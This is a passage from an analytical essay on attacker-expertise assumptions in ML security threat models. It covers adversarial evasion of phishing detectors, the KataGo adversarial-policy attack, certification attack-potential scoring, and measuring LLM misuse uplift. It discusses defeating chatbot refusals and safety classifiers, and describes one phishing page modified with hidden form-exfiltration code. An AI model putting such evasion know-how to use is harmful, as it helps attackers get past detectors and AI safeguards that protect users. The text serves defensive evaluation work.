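On the phishing data, the basic attack without the rules fooled the model 99.8% of the time, but four in five of the resulting records broke at least one rule. Using the mined rules more than tripled the share of records that fooled the model without breaking any. So an attacker with no experience of phishing pages could learn much of what they needed from a public dataset. Even without a dataset, they could do fairly well by changing fewer features, since a record that differs little from a real one is less likely to be impossible.

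If an attacker can learn the constraints from data, a defender gains little when the attacker doesn't already know them. But these figures probably exaggerate how well this works, because Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same mined rules both to help the attacker and to judge the results. The rules are also imperfect, since 11.7% of genuine test records in the bank data broke at least one of them.

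The researchers checked the quality of the mined rules by comparing them with handwritten ones. One handwritten rule for the bank data says that students are single and no older than 35. This is true of 99.8% of the records, but it is obviously not a real constraint on bank customers. The choice of rules also greatly affects how secure a model looks. On the bank data, the attack succeeded about 78% of the time under a small, poor set of rules and about 30% under a better one.

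Ben-Tov and colleagues used several versions of the attack to choose which features to change on 11 recent, real phishing pages, then tried to make those changes by hand. With the best versions, they could do so for about 55% of the pages. But adding the mined rules did not produce more workable pages than the sparse attack alone, because the rules missed subtle relations between different proportions of links.

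The manual work required some domain expertise that the rules could not supply. For one page, the attack called for an address one character longer with one digit fewer, and for a function that emails the form's contents. The researchers put this function in JavaScript that never runs, so the page looked and behaved as before. A beginner with the same instructions might have changed what the victim saw, or broken the page. In Pierazzi and colleagues' terms, the data helped with the constraints but not with the available transformations.

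### Is a constraint domain expertise or system knowledge?

The constraints that Simonetto and colleagues call "domain knowledge" come from several sources. In the botnet data, one constraint is that a packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes. The researchers present this as a property of network communication, so it should apply to other traffic classifiers too and counts as domain expertise. In the loan data, an applicant can't change 19 of the features because Lending Club controls them, and an attacker needs facts about this particular lender to know which ones they are. The permitted range of each loan feature is its range in the training data.

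A constraint can also be a check that the system runs. Simonetto and colleagues describe a monitor that quarantines any rule-breaking record and returns a rejection. The rule may be common knowledge, but knowing that the monitor exists requires knowledge of the system. An attacker who doesn't know about the monitor might not realise why the system rejected the record.

Most constraints require some of both. Anyone familiar with web addresses knows that a hostname is part of the address and so can't be longer than it, but this helps an attacker only if they know that the model uses both lengths as features. Companies also calculate new features from the raw input and may keep them secret. An expert can't deliberately follow a rule about a feature they don't know exists, and a dataset helps only if it records the same features as the target. Ben-Tov and colleagues interpret their attacks without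 mined rules as showing what happens when the attacker has no data to learn the rules from, while Simonetto and colleagues interpret a very similar comparison as showing the value of domain knowledge.

The simulated ignorant attacker is therefore more like a data scientist who edits a spreadsheet without reading the column headings than a novice phisher. A novice who edits a real phishing page can't make its hostname longer than its address, however little they know about web addresses. They would make other mistakes, such as breaking the login form or making changes that don't affect the detector. The gap between the two attackers shouldn't be treated as the gap between a novice and an expert.

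The experiments give better evidence about how to test a system. A lender who tested RLN using the surrogate attack without constraints would report an accuracy of 68.0%, almost the same as with no attack. Adding ten rules about loan records to the same kind of attack lowers accuracy to 23.1%. The first result is weak evidence of the model's security, because the attack mostly failed for a reason that an attacker could fix. This supports testing under the expert assumption, at least for constraints that an attacker can learn from public data or general knowledge.

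A tester who uses the constraints can still overstate robustness by running too weak an attack. Against RLN on the botnet data, the genetic search with constraints left accuracy at 94.0%. When Simonetto and colleagues gave the search four times as many model evaluations, accuracy fell to 1.0%. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier reached a 60% success rate on phishing data and concluded that constraints make models considerably harder to attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with a better attack and the same general type of constraint.

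A tester can report results for both informed and ignorant attackers without defining separate threat models by expertise. The tester can assume one expert attacker and vary which features and checks that attacker knows about.

### Beating a Go program without being good at Go

Domain knowledge helped the attacker in most of these experiments. But in the board game Go, a program with very little skill at the game beat one that was better than any human.

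KataGo is a Go program that plays better than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it. The new program played a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

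The attacking program lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, though a reasonably good human player would have noticed. The attacking program had learned to exploit this weakness without learning much about Go.

An evaluation that relied only on Go experts could therefore have missed the attack. Strong players had been using such programs for years, apparently without finding this weakness. They could have played the winning moves but had no reason to try them, because the strategy works poorly against a competent human. The researchers found the weakness through ML expertise and extensive access to the target. The expert assumption covers this case only if the tester counts skill in attacking neural networks, as well as skill at Go, as expertise.

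Expertise in Go became useful once the method was known. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, studied the program's games, learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, so a player who learned it could use it against more than one system.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-constructed positions that illustrate it, repeated training against new attacking programs, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new program trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original ring strategy. A person who had only memorised the published method might have failed against the improved defences,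 but someone who could train a new attacker, or who understood the strategy well enough to adapt it, still had a good chance.

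## Should expertise be counted as a cost?

The attack on KataGo was much harder to find than to learn. The expert assumption doesn't account for such differences, because it assumes the attacker can do whatever an expert could, however much effort that takes. The main alternative is to leave expertise out of the description of the attacker's knowledge and count it as a cost of the attack, which affects how likely someone is to attempt it.

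### Cost in a threat model

Apruzzese and colleagues partly support counting expertise as a cost. They want threat models to estimate the attack's cost, including human effort. They reason that an attacker with enough resources can beat any system, so a security measure can only raise the attacker's costs, either by making the attack take more resources or by making failure worse for the attacker, such as by getting them caught. The defender also has to spend resources to build, run and maintain the measure.

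This position is compatible with their reply to the reviewer if the two apply at different stages of a test. They seem to conflict because it is hard to see how a cost could include domain knowledge if nobody can quantify it. But testers can assume an expert while they look for attacks, and then estimate how much expertise each attack they found would require. Only the second stage needs a measure of skill, and a rough one is enough. It is also easier to judge what skill an attack requires than to infer a contestant's skill from a leaderboard.

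The cost of expertise also depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. If finding an attack costs *F*, each use costs a further *r*, and the attacker uses it *n* times, then

cost per use = *F*/*n* + *r*

Suppose an expert charges €100 an hour and needs 40 hours to find a disguise that gets phishing pages past a detector, and that each page then costs €1 to disguise. A single page costs €4,001, but 10,000 pages cost €1.40 each. If the detector's owner spots the disguise and blocks it after 100 pages, the cost per page is €41.

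In the Twitter discussion where he made his bet, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos also wrote that the expensive part of the attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not computing an adversarial example. If the attacks share such a feature, a defender can block them all at once, which keeps *n* small.

### How certification scores an attack

Security certification already treats expertise as a cost. The Common Criteria (2022) are an international scheme under which laboratories test IT products. Evaluators score the effort an attack needs, called attack potential, by adding up points for five factors, one of which is expertise. The scheme's evaluation manual and the standard ISO/IEC 18045 both contain this method.

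| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
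| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The manual defines expertise as general knowledge of the underlying principles, the type of product or the methods of attack, so it covers both domain expertise and ML expertise. Knowledge of the target means information about the particular product, and the points for it depend on how closely the developer guards that information. The manual describes such knowledge as "distinct from generic expertise, but not unrelated to it". Apruzzese and colleagues draw essentially the same distinction, except that the manual gives points for both.

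The total determines how much attack potential an attacker needs. It also limits the level of vulnerability testing (VAN.1 to VAN.5) the product can pass if the attack succeeds.

| Score | Attack potential required | Highest level the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

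A product fails if even one successful attack has too low a score. Expertise has the lowest maximum of the five factors, at 8 points out of a possible 57. The manual describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them to the technology.

### Two attacks on one detector

Suppose the owner of a phishing detector runs a public website where anyone can submit a page and see the verdict. Two attackers know only what anyone can learn from the website. One, a layman, downloads a free tool that makes random changes to a page and runs it for seven weeks until a version gets past the detector. The other, an expert, alters a page by hand and gets it past the detector in two days. Both use ordinary computers.

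| Factor | Layman with a tool | Expert by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity, if nobody monitors the queries | 0 | 0 |
| **Total without monitoring** | **7 (Basic)** | **7 (Basic)** |
| Window of opportunity, if the owner monitors the queries | 10 | 4 |
| **Total with monitoring** | **17 (Moderate)** | **11 (Enhanced-Basic)** |

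Without monitoring, the two attacks get the same score. According to the manual, expertise can substitute for time, and here six points of expertise replace six points of time. A query count would have made the two attacks look very different, as it did in the phishing contest.

With monitoring, both attackers risk detection while they use the website. The layman needs access for more than a month, which is rated difficult in the manual, while the expert needs two days, which is rated moderate. The expert's attack now has fewer points in total, even with the points for expertise.

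A laboratory that tried only the layman's attack would conclude that the monitored detector could pass VAN.3, but the expert's attack lowers that level to VAN.2. So even a scheme that counts expertise toward an attack's difficulty needs experts to look for attacks, or it will overestimate the difficulty of the easiest one.

### Which attackers count

A product's certification level sets the attack scores it has to resist, so the expertise an attack requires affects whether it counts against the product. An attack that takes three months (10 points), restricted information (3) and specialised equipment (4) would score 17 if a layman could carry it out, and a product that fell to it would fail VAN.4. If the same attack required an expert, it would score 23, and the product could still pass.

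In this sense, attackers with different expertise do fall under different threat models, contrary to the reply to the reviewer. But an expert with little time and a layman with plenty may fall into the same band, as in the detector example, so the scheme does not sort attackers into experts and laymen.

Under the Common Criteria, whoever writes a product's security requirements can also assume an expert attacker, by fixing individual factors instead of a total. In the manual's example, the attacker is an expert in that type of technology and has specialised equipment. How much the evaluator must know also depends on the VAN level. Under the manual, evaluators at VAN.1 and VAN.2 should be familiar with public bulletins and mailing lists on security flaws, but need not know the academic research. From VAN.3 upwards, they must also search conference papers and university theses for known weaknesses.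 This resembles the earlier proposal to define an expert by the techniques published at the time of the test.

Such a scheme can also cover state-backed attackers, whom Apruzzese and colleagues put in a separate bracket. Suppose a state spends five months on an attack that requires multiple experts, bespoke equipment and difficult access. The attack scores 40 even if it uses only public information about the target. Even VAN.5 doesn't require a product to resist it, and an evaluator who discovered it would report it as a residual vulnerability, meaning one that remains but can't be exploited by the assumed attackers.

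A high score doesn't prove that a state would find the attack expensive, though, because the score measures what the attack needs, not what the attacker already has. An intelligence agency that employs the experts and owns the equipment for other purposes might pay little extra to attack one more product. It might also choose not to attack. According to the manual, a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary expertise, while an expert with little motivation may not use theirs. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that a state should not be the default attacker, but the reason has more to do with the target's value than with the limits of a state's budget.

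### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives the whole attack one score. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores finding an attack (identification) separately from repeating it on another card (exploitation). A European certification group endorsed this version in March 2025, but it becomes binding only when the European Commission adopts it.

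| Factor | Level | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Elapsed time | Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| | More than a month | 5 | 8 |

The split exists because the person who finds an attack may publish a script. The rules score the repeat as if someone else carried it out with step-by-step instructions from the finder. The finder may have had to infer what happens inside a chip from its power consumption, while the next person only has to apply a pulse at the right moment. If the finder extracted a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack gets no points.

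Suppose an expert with specialised equipment needs three weeks to find an attack, using a few cards and public information. Finding it scores 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, or 11 in total. If every repetition also needed three weeks, an expert and the same equipment, it would add 14 points (6, 4 and 4). The total would be 25, and the card would resist attackers with Moderate potential. If a proficient person could repeat the attack in an afternoon with the script and the same equipment, that would add only 9 points (3, 2 and 4). The total would be 20, and the card would resist only attackers with Basic potential.

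ENISA also defines the levels of expertise more usefully than the general manual does. An expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones to a new target, while a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings. Laboratories must rate the attack as if outsiders were carrying it out, even if their own staff already worked out the procedure on an earlier product.

The smart-card total still credits a product for the first attacker's effort. For methods that work on many products, the certification body sets a date after which the time and expertise used to develop the method no longer add points.

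Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, are quicker to stop counting the expertise needed to develop an attack. They study physical attacks on car electronics under the car security standard ISO/SAE 21434. In the standard's similar points table, a score of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Because cars can stay in service for well over a decade, Breier and Hou rate an attack by the effort needed to repeat a known method, unless there is evidence that each attacker has to redo the original work. Their reference scores assume unlimited access and no special countermeasures.

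| Attack | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Read memory through an open debug port | 4 (high feasibility) | 3 (high) |
| Disturb the voltage to get past an access check | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) |
| Work out a key from power consumption | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) |
| Disturb a start-up or update check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) |

None of these followers is a layman. In the last case, the follower must still be an expert, because they have to search again for the right position and timing on each target. The whole drop of 16 points comes from time saved. In the two middle cases, half of the drop comes from time and half from expertise. A published method therefore doesn't always let a beginner repeat an expert's work, but it can greatly reduce the time, and sometimes the expertise, that the work requires.

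One expert can find an attack that many less skilled people can then use. This favours the expert assumption when a company chooses which attacks to test, even if few of its attackers are experts. The strength of this argument depends on whether experts share their methods and how long those methods keep working. ENISA calls full sharing the worst case and notes that it may not happen between rival criminal organisations. A phishing detector's owner may be able to block a known trick within hours, while a weakness in a car's hardware may last as long as the car.

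### How reliable are the scores?

People in the industry have criticised attack-potential ratings. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues found that the ratings are inconsistent and often don't reflect reality, and that analysts interpret the window-of-opportunity factor very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones.

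The point values also vary between versions. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes an older method for cars that uses the same five bands as the Common Criteria. An attack that takes two months gets 7 points for time under the Common Criteria, 10 under the older method, and 17 under the example values in ISO/SAE 21434. If the attack also requires an expert but nothing else out of the ordinary, its totals are 13, 16 and 23, which fall into three different bands.

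Even the Common Criteria manual doesn't apply its own tables consistently. In its worked example, a layman guesses a numerical passcode at an unguarded terminal. The user has chosen four different digits and the system forbids runs such as 3456, which leaves 5,026 possible codes. At 60 guesses an hour, the layman needs about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point, but the tables would give it 2, one for taking more than a day and one for "easy" access. The manual also says the score is too low to count as Basic, although its Basic band starts at 0. Neither mistake would change a certificate, but they show how easily two evaluators could reach different totals.

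A method that ignores effort isn't necessarily better. ISO/SAE 21434 offers two other ways to rate feasibility, one based only on how remote the attacker can be and one that also considers the attack's complexity and the privileges it needs. Breier and Hou show that both give the lowest rating to every attack that requires physical access, so an attack through an open debug port would be rated the same as one on a well-protected chip.

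A single total also hides too much. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, developed indicators for the damage from attacks on ML models in autonomous vehicles and for the effort the attacker needs. They concluded that no single value could represent the effort and that users must interpret four values separately. The two attacks on the phishing detector both scored 7 without monitoring, so an owner who saw only those totals would not realise that monitoring would hinder one attack much more than the other.

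Scoring can also understate the difficulty of attacks with several steps. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation for an industry body that certifies secure devices, complains that evaluators use the smart-card method on products it wasn't designed for, and that it hardly considers multi-part attacks. His example is an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip, which exploited four vulnerabilities. Finding each one scores only 6 to 8 points, but the attacker needed all four. Under ENISA's rules, an expert who links four vulnerabilities normally gets no more points for expertise than one who exploits a single vulnerability. The same problem would arise with Facebook's four layers of spam defence.

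O'Donoghue also divides expertise into general skill in analysing software and experience with a type of product, such as one developer's usual architecture and countermeasures. He separates both from knowledge of the target, meaning the availability of information about it. Someone who has spent years attacking one company's phishing detectors would already have product experience when the company released a new one. This experience falls between domain expertise and system knowledge. A threat model would need to mention it because it helps against that company's products but much less against a competitor's.

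*FRAME* (2025) scores the risk of attacks on ML systems in general. It computes each attack's score from its feasibility, impact and success rate, and derives the feasibility from a questionnaire about the system. Including the success rate corrects an omission in scores based only on cost, since an attack that never works poses little threat even if it costs nothing.

### Defending against cheap attacks first

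Many practitioners conclude from the economics that defenders should deal with the cheapest attacks first. Berlin, a Sophos employee, wrote in 2022 that adversarial examples were not the company's primary concern because many attacks that were more common already got past detectors. If a phisher can keep a page online by moving it to a new address, a company gains little from making its logo recogniser harder to fool.

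Breier and Hou turn this reasoning into a rule that one attack dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and requires no more of any of the five factors. If an attacker can read a key through an open debug port, there is little point in paying a laboratory to find out whether an expert could also recover it from the chip's power consumption. The rule compares the factors one by one, so it doesn't depend on the disputed point values. Breier and Hou also examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. Researchers chose to carry out and publish these attacks, so they don't show what criminals do, but they support checking the simple routes first.

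Companies give attacks on ML low priority, but this is weaker evidence because it may reflect a lack of knowledge as much as a calculation of costs. When Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies about such attacks in 2020, most participants did not know how to respond.

A manufacturer that deals with easier attacks first may still have to consider harder ones later. Once it closes the debug port, measuring the power consumption may be the easiest attack left. Breier and Hou therefore postpone the decision about the harder attack until the manufacturer has dealt with the easier one. They dismiss the harder attack for good only if the manufacturer can't remove the easier one or has decided to accept its risk.

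Expensive attacks can also become cheap without any change to the product. Equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage now costs as little as tens of dollars, according to Breier and Hou. ENISA expects to revise its equipment list as tools become cheaper and more widely available. AI models may also lower the price of expertise.

Research can also find attacks that require less knowledge. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) compares attacks on a car's internal network that try to push the car out of its lane without setting off its monitors. Five simple attacks failed. At least one monitor detected each of the first four, and the fifth did not move the car out of its lane. Of the two attacks that succeeded, one required a model of the vehicle and had a low feasibility rating, while the other required only recorded network traffic and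 had a high rating.

A manufacturer who knew only about the first successful attack could reasonably have put off dealing with undetected attacks. The second attack immediately made that judgement wrong. Cost alone is also a poor guide to priorities, since all five simple attacks cost less than the two that worked. The usual risk scores, which combine feasibility with impact, were identical for attacks that the monitors detected to very different degrees.

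A cost estimate for an ML system therefore reflects only the attacks known when someone made it. Breier and Hou require manufacturers to watch for published attacks on the same family of components for as long as they support the product, and to reopen a decision when one appears. The owner of a detector that faces new tricks every week would have to revise the estimate much more often than a car manufacturer would.

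## Does the answer change when an AI model supplies the expertise?

Attackers who lack expertise have always been able to learn it, hire an expert, or copy an expert's work. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are another source of expertise. Whether this undermines the expert assumption depends on whose threat model it is. A company that develops an LLM needs to know how much harm the LLM adds, while the owner of a phishing detector needs to know whether the detector can withstand an attacker who uses an LLM.

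### Why the expert assumption fails for misuse

Suppose someone uses an LLM to get help with a harmful task they couldn't do alone, such as making a weapon. Some people would have succeeded without the LLM, so the developer can't blame the LLM for all the successes of its users. The relevant quantity is uplift, the chance of success with the LLM minus the chance without it. For a person with expertise *e*,

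*U*(*e*) = *P*(success with the LLM, given *e*) − *P*(success without it, given *e*)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Person | Without the LLM | With the LLM | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 |
| Trained person | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 2.3 |
| Expert | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 1.1 |

The expert assumption relies on experts being able to do whatever novices can. That is true here, since the expert has the best chance of success in both columns. But we can't infer from this who has the largest difference between the columns, which in this case is the trained person. A developer that tested the LLM only with experts would find an uplift of 5 points and might conclude that the LLM was fairly harmless.

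Real figures would probably have roughly this shape. An expert who already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points. A novice has more room to improve, but may lack so many skills that help with one of them changes little.

A simple calculation shows the second effect. Suppose the task has five necessary steps, and the LLM prevents one in six of each person's failures at every step. A novice's success rate per step rises from 40% to 50%, which raises their chance of completing all five from 1.0% to 3.1%. For someone who goes from 70% to 75% per step, the chance rises from 16.8% to 23.7%. For an expert who goes from 94% to 95%, it rises from 73.4% to 77.4%. The middle person gains the most in percentage points, even though the LLM prevents the same share of failures for everyone.

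The group with the largest uplift may not add the most harm, because it may be small. If 1,000 novices, 50 trained people and 2 experts were all willing to try, the uplifts in the table would produce about 20, 12.5 and 0.1 extra successes. A developer therefore needs an estimate for each group, and can't get one by assuming that every attacker is an expert.

### Thresholds that name the user

AI companies already write their rules this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the capabilities at which OpenAI must add safeguards against severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is similar, and its "system card" for each new LLM reports whether the model has reached the policy's thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes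 two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also distinguishes between users in its example policy, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Document | Who the LLM helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
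| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Make a known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Anyone who would otherwise need rare expert talent | Develop a new weapon |
| METR, first case | A "nontechnical expert" | Develop, acquire or use a chemical or biological weapon |
| METR, second case | An expert | Develop a weapon of the highest severity |

Each row pairs a type of user with a task that the user would probably fail at without help. An expert may not need an LLM to make a known weapon, but could have very little chance of developing a new one alone. In that case, the expert is in much the same position as the novice in the table of invented figures.

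These are separate threat models by design, with different consequences. At the High level, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases the LLM. At the Critical level, it must stop developing the LLM until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also restricts its main categories to "net new" harms, meaning those that the same type of attacker could not have caused at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A harm that experts could already cause in 2021 would therefore still count as net new if LLMs enabled novices to cause it.

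The High and Critical levels may leave a gap between them. In the invented example, the LLM gives trained people 25 points of uplift and novices 2. If it gave experts no help with new weapons, it would stay below Critical, and whether it reached High would depend on what counts as a "basic relevant technical background". A biology graduate has that background, and a student who has taken one laboratory course may have it too. An evaluator who recruited only students might find little uplift and miss the group that gained most.

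Skilled users are a real concern. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions both people with minimal expertise and "highly skilled actors" as potential misusers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This doesn't establish what the scientists intended or how much Claude helped them, but an evaluation that used only novices would have been a poor guide to the risk they posed.

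Developers are also turning their attention to higher levels of expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 shares several of the weaknesses that Anthropic thought disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2, and these limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic had made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, "with some uncertainty".

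Once an LLM has passed the novice threshold, evaluators still have to determine whether it can replace experts, which is harder to test. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published on the forum LessWrong, recommends new CB-2 tests developed with third parties, more evaluations run by people, and independent risk assessments.

Both companies' thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among recent policy changes. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework, so the 2025 wording may not last.

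### A trial with 153 novices

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who attempt the same task with and without an LLM. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to work with either LLMs and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

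The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, which together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
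| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main outcome, the LLM group did slightly worse, with four successes against the internet group's five. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates (LLM to internet) is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with LLMs either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The work proved much harder than Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the trial, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to succeed.

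After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. This ratio can't be compared directly with uplift in percentage points, because it would add 2 points to a 5% success rate and 20 points to a 50% success rate.

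The LLM group also got further through the work. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This roughly fits the five-step calculation, since a small advantage at each step has little effect on the final result when most people fail somewhere. The LLMs gave usable instructions for cell culture, but in the molecular cloning task they often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

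Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas an expert can discard bad suggestions and use the good ones. If so, a trained person would gain more from the same LLM than a novice. The trial can't confirm this, because it had no trained group. The researchers found no difference by prior biology experience on the cell culture task, but 84% of participants had scored 10 or less out of 30 on the experience survey.

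The LLMs in the trial are also older ones, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. So the trial's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

In another respect, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a criminal. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they practised the stages without having to combine them into one project. OpenAI calls physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. A novice who learned every necessary technique from an LLM would still need access to a laboratory.

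### Skill in the field and skill with the LLM

Developers train LLMs to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate ML models that detect and block such requests. A person who wants to misuse an LLM has to get past these safeguards. That takes a different skill from biology, and a person may have either skill without the other.

Hong and colleagues removed most of this obstacle by using LLMs without safety classifiers, so their result is about what LLMs can teach, not who can get them to teach it. Their participants still needed a third skill, asking good questions of an LLM that doesn't refuse, and all of them had four hours of training in it. Those who used the LLMs more did not do detectably better at cell culture, so practice alone may not be enough.

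If a refusal leaves a person no better off than before, we can write

uplift in use = *c* × *U*(*e*)

where *c* is the person's chance of getting the LLM to help. In the invented example, a novice with a 90% chance would gain 1.8 points and a trained person with a 10% chance would gain 2.5. The trained person still gains more, despite being much worse at getting past the safeguards.

The expert assumption works well for *c*. A chatbot is an ML system that includes an LLM and classifiers, and a person who tries to get a forbidden answer from it is attacking it. Greater skill at such attacks can only increase the person's chance of success, and one expert may publish a method that many others can copy. So a developer should test its safeguards against people who are very good at defeating them.

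The developer can't make the same assumption about the harmful field. It should pair expertise in defeating safeguards with several levels of skill in biology or chemistry, because it doesn't know in advance where *U*(*e*) is highest. Testers can approximate expertise in defeating safeguards by removing the safeguards, which sets *c* to 1. Anthropic does something similar when it tests Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but fewer restrictions, to find out what the underlying model can do.

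Some users don't need to defeat the biological safeguards on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic relaxes them for people and organisations it has vetted so that they can do legitimate research. These users are likely to be trained scientists, who in the invented example have the most to gain from the LLM, for good or bad purposes. The protection against misuse by these users comes from the vetting, and a tester who only tried to trick the classifiers would not learn how well the vetting works.

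### An AI model as a hired expert

The owner of a phishing detector, by contrast, cares about the attacker's chance of success with the LLM and can ignore uplift. A page that gets through harms victims just as much whether the phisher or an LLM wrote the HTML. In the table of invented figures, the chance of success with the LLM is highest for the expert, so the expert assumption applies again.

The one change is that the worst-case attacker is now an expert with an LLM, who has a better chance of succeeding than an expert without one. Testers should therefore give their expert the best AI models that an attacker could plausibly use. This may add skills that no human expert on the team has, just as a program trained against KataGo found a strategy that strong Go players had missed.

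The developers' own rules reflect the difference between the two cases. A user's expertise matters less when the model does more of the work, and the cybersecurity thresholds in OpenAI's framework don't mention the user's background. An LLM reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an attack on a reasonably well-protected target from start to finish. It can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

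In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an LLM, Astra, had reached the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This is OpenAI's own assessment, and it applies when Astra has "the right tools and access". An ordinary criminal may not be able to get Astra to do this, because OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for an LLM at this level.

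Other leading LLMs may be less capable. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, although it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in the system card. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic tested it on computer use and coding without the extra safeguards used in its products. An attacker's access to the model's expertise may therefore depend heavily on those safeguards.

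### Whether beginners gain the most

AI may help the least skilled attackers most, since they have the most to learn. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They note that AI misuse in cybersecurity ranges from low-skilled individuals writing more convincing phishing emails to states developing more advanced malware, and they cite reports from 2025 of AI giving attackers meaningful help.

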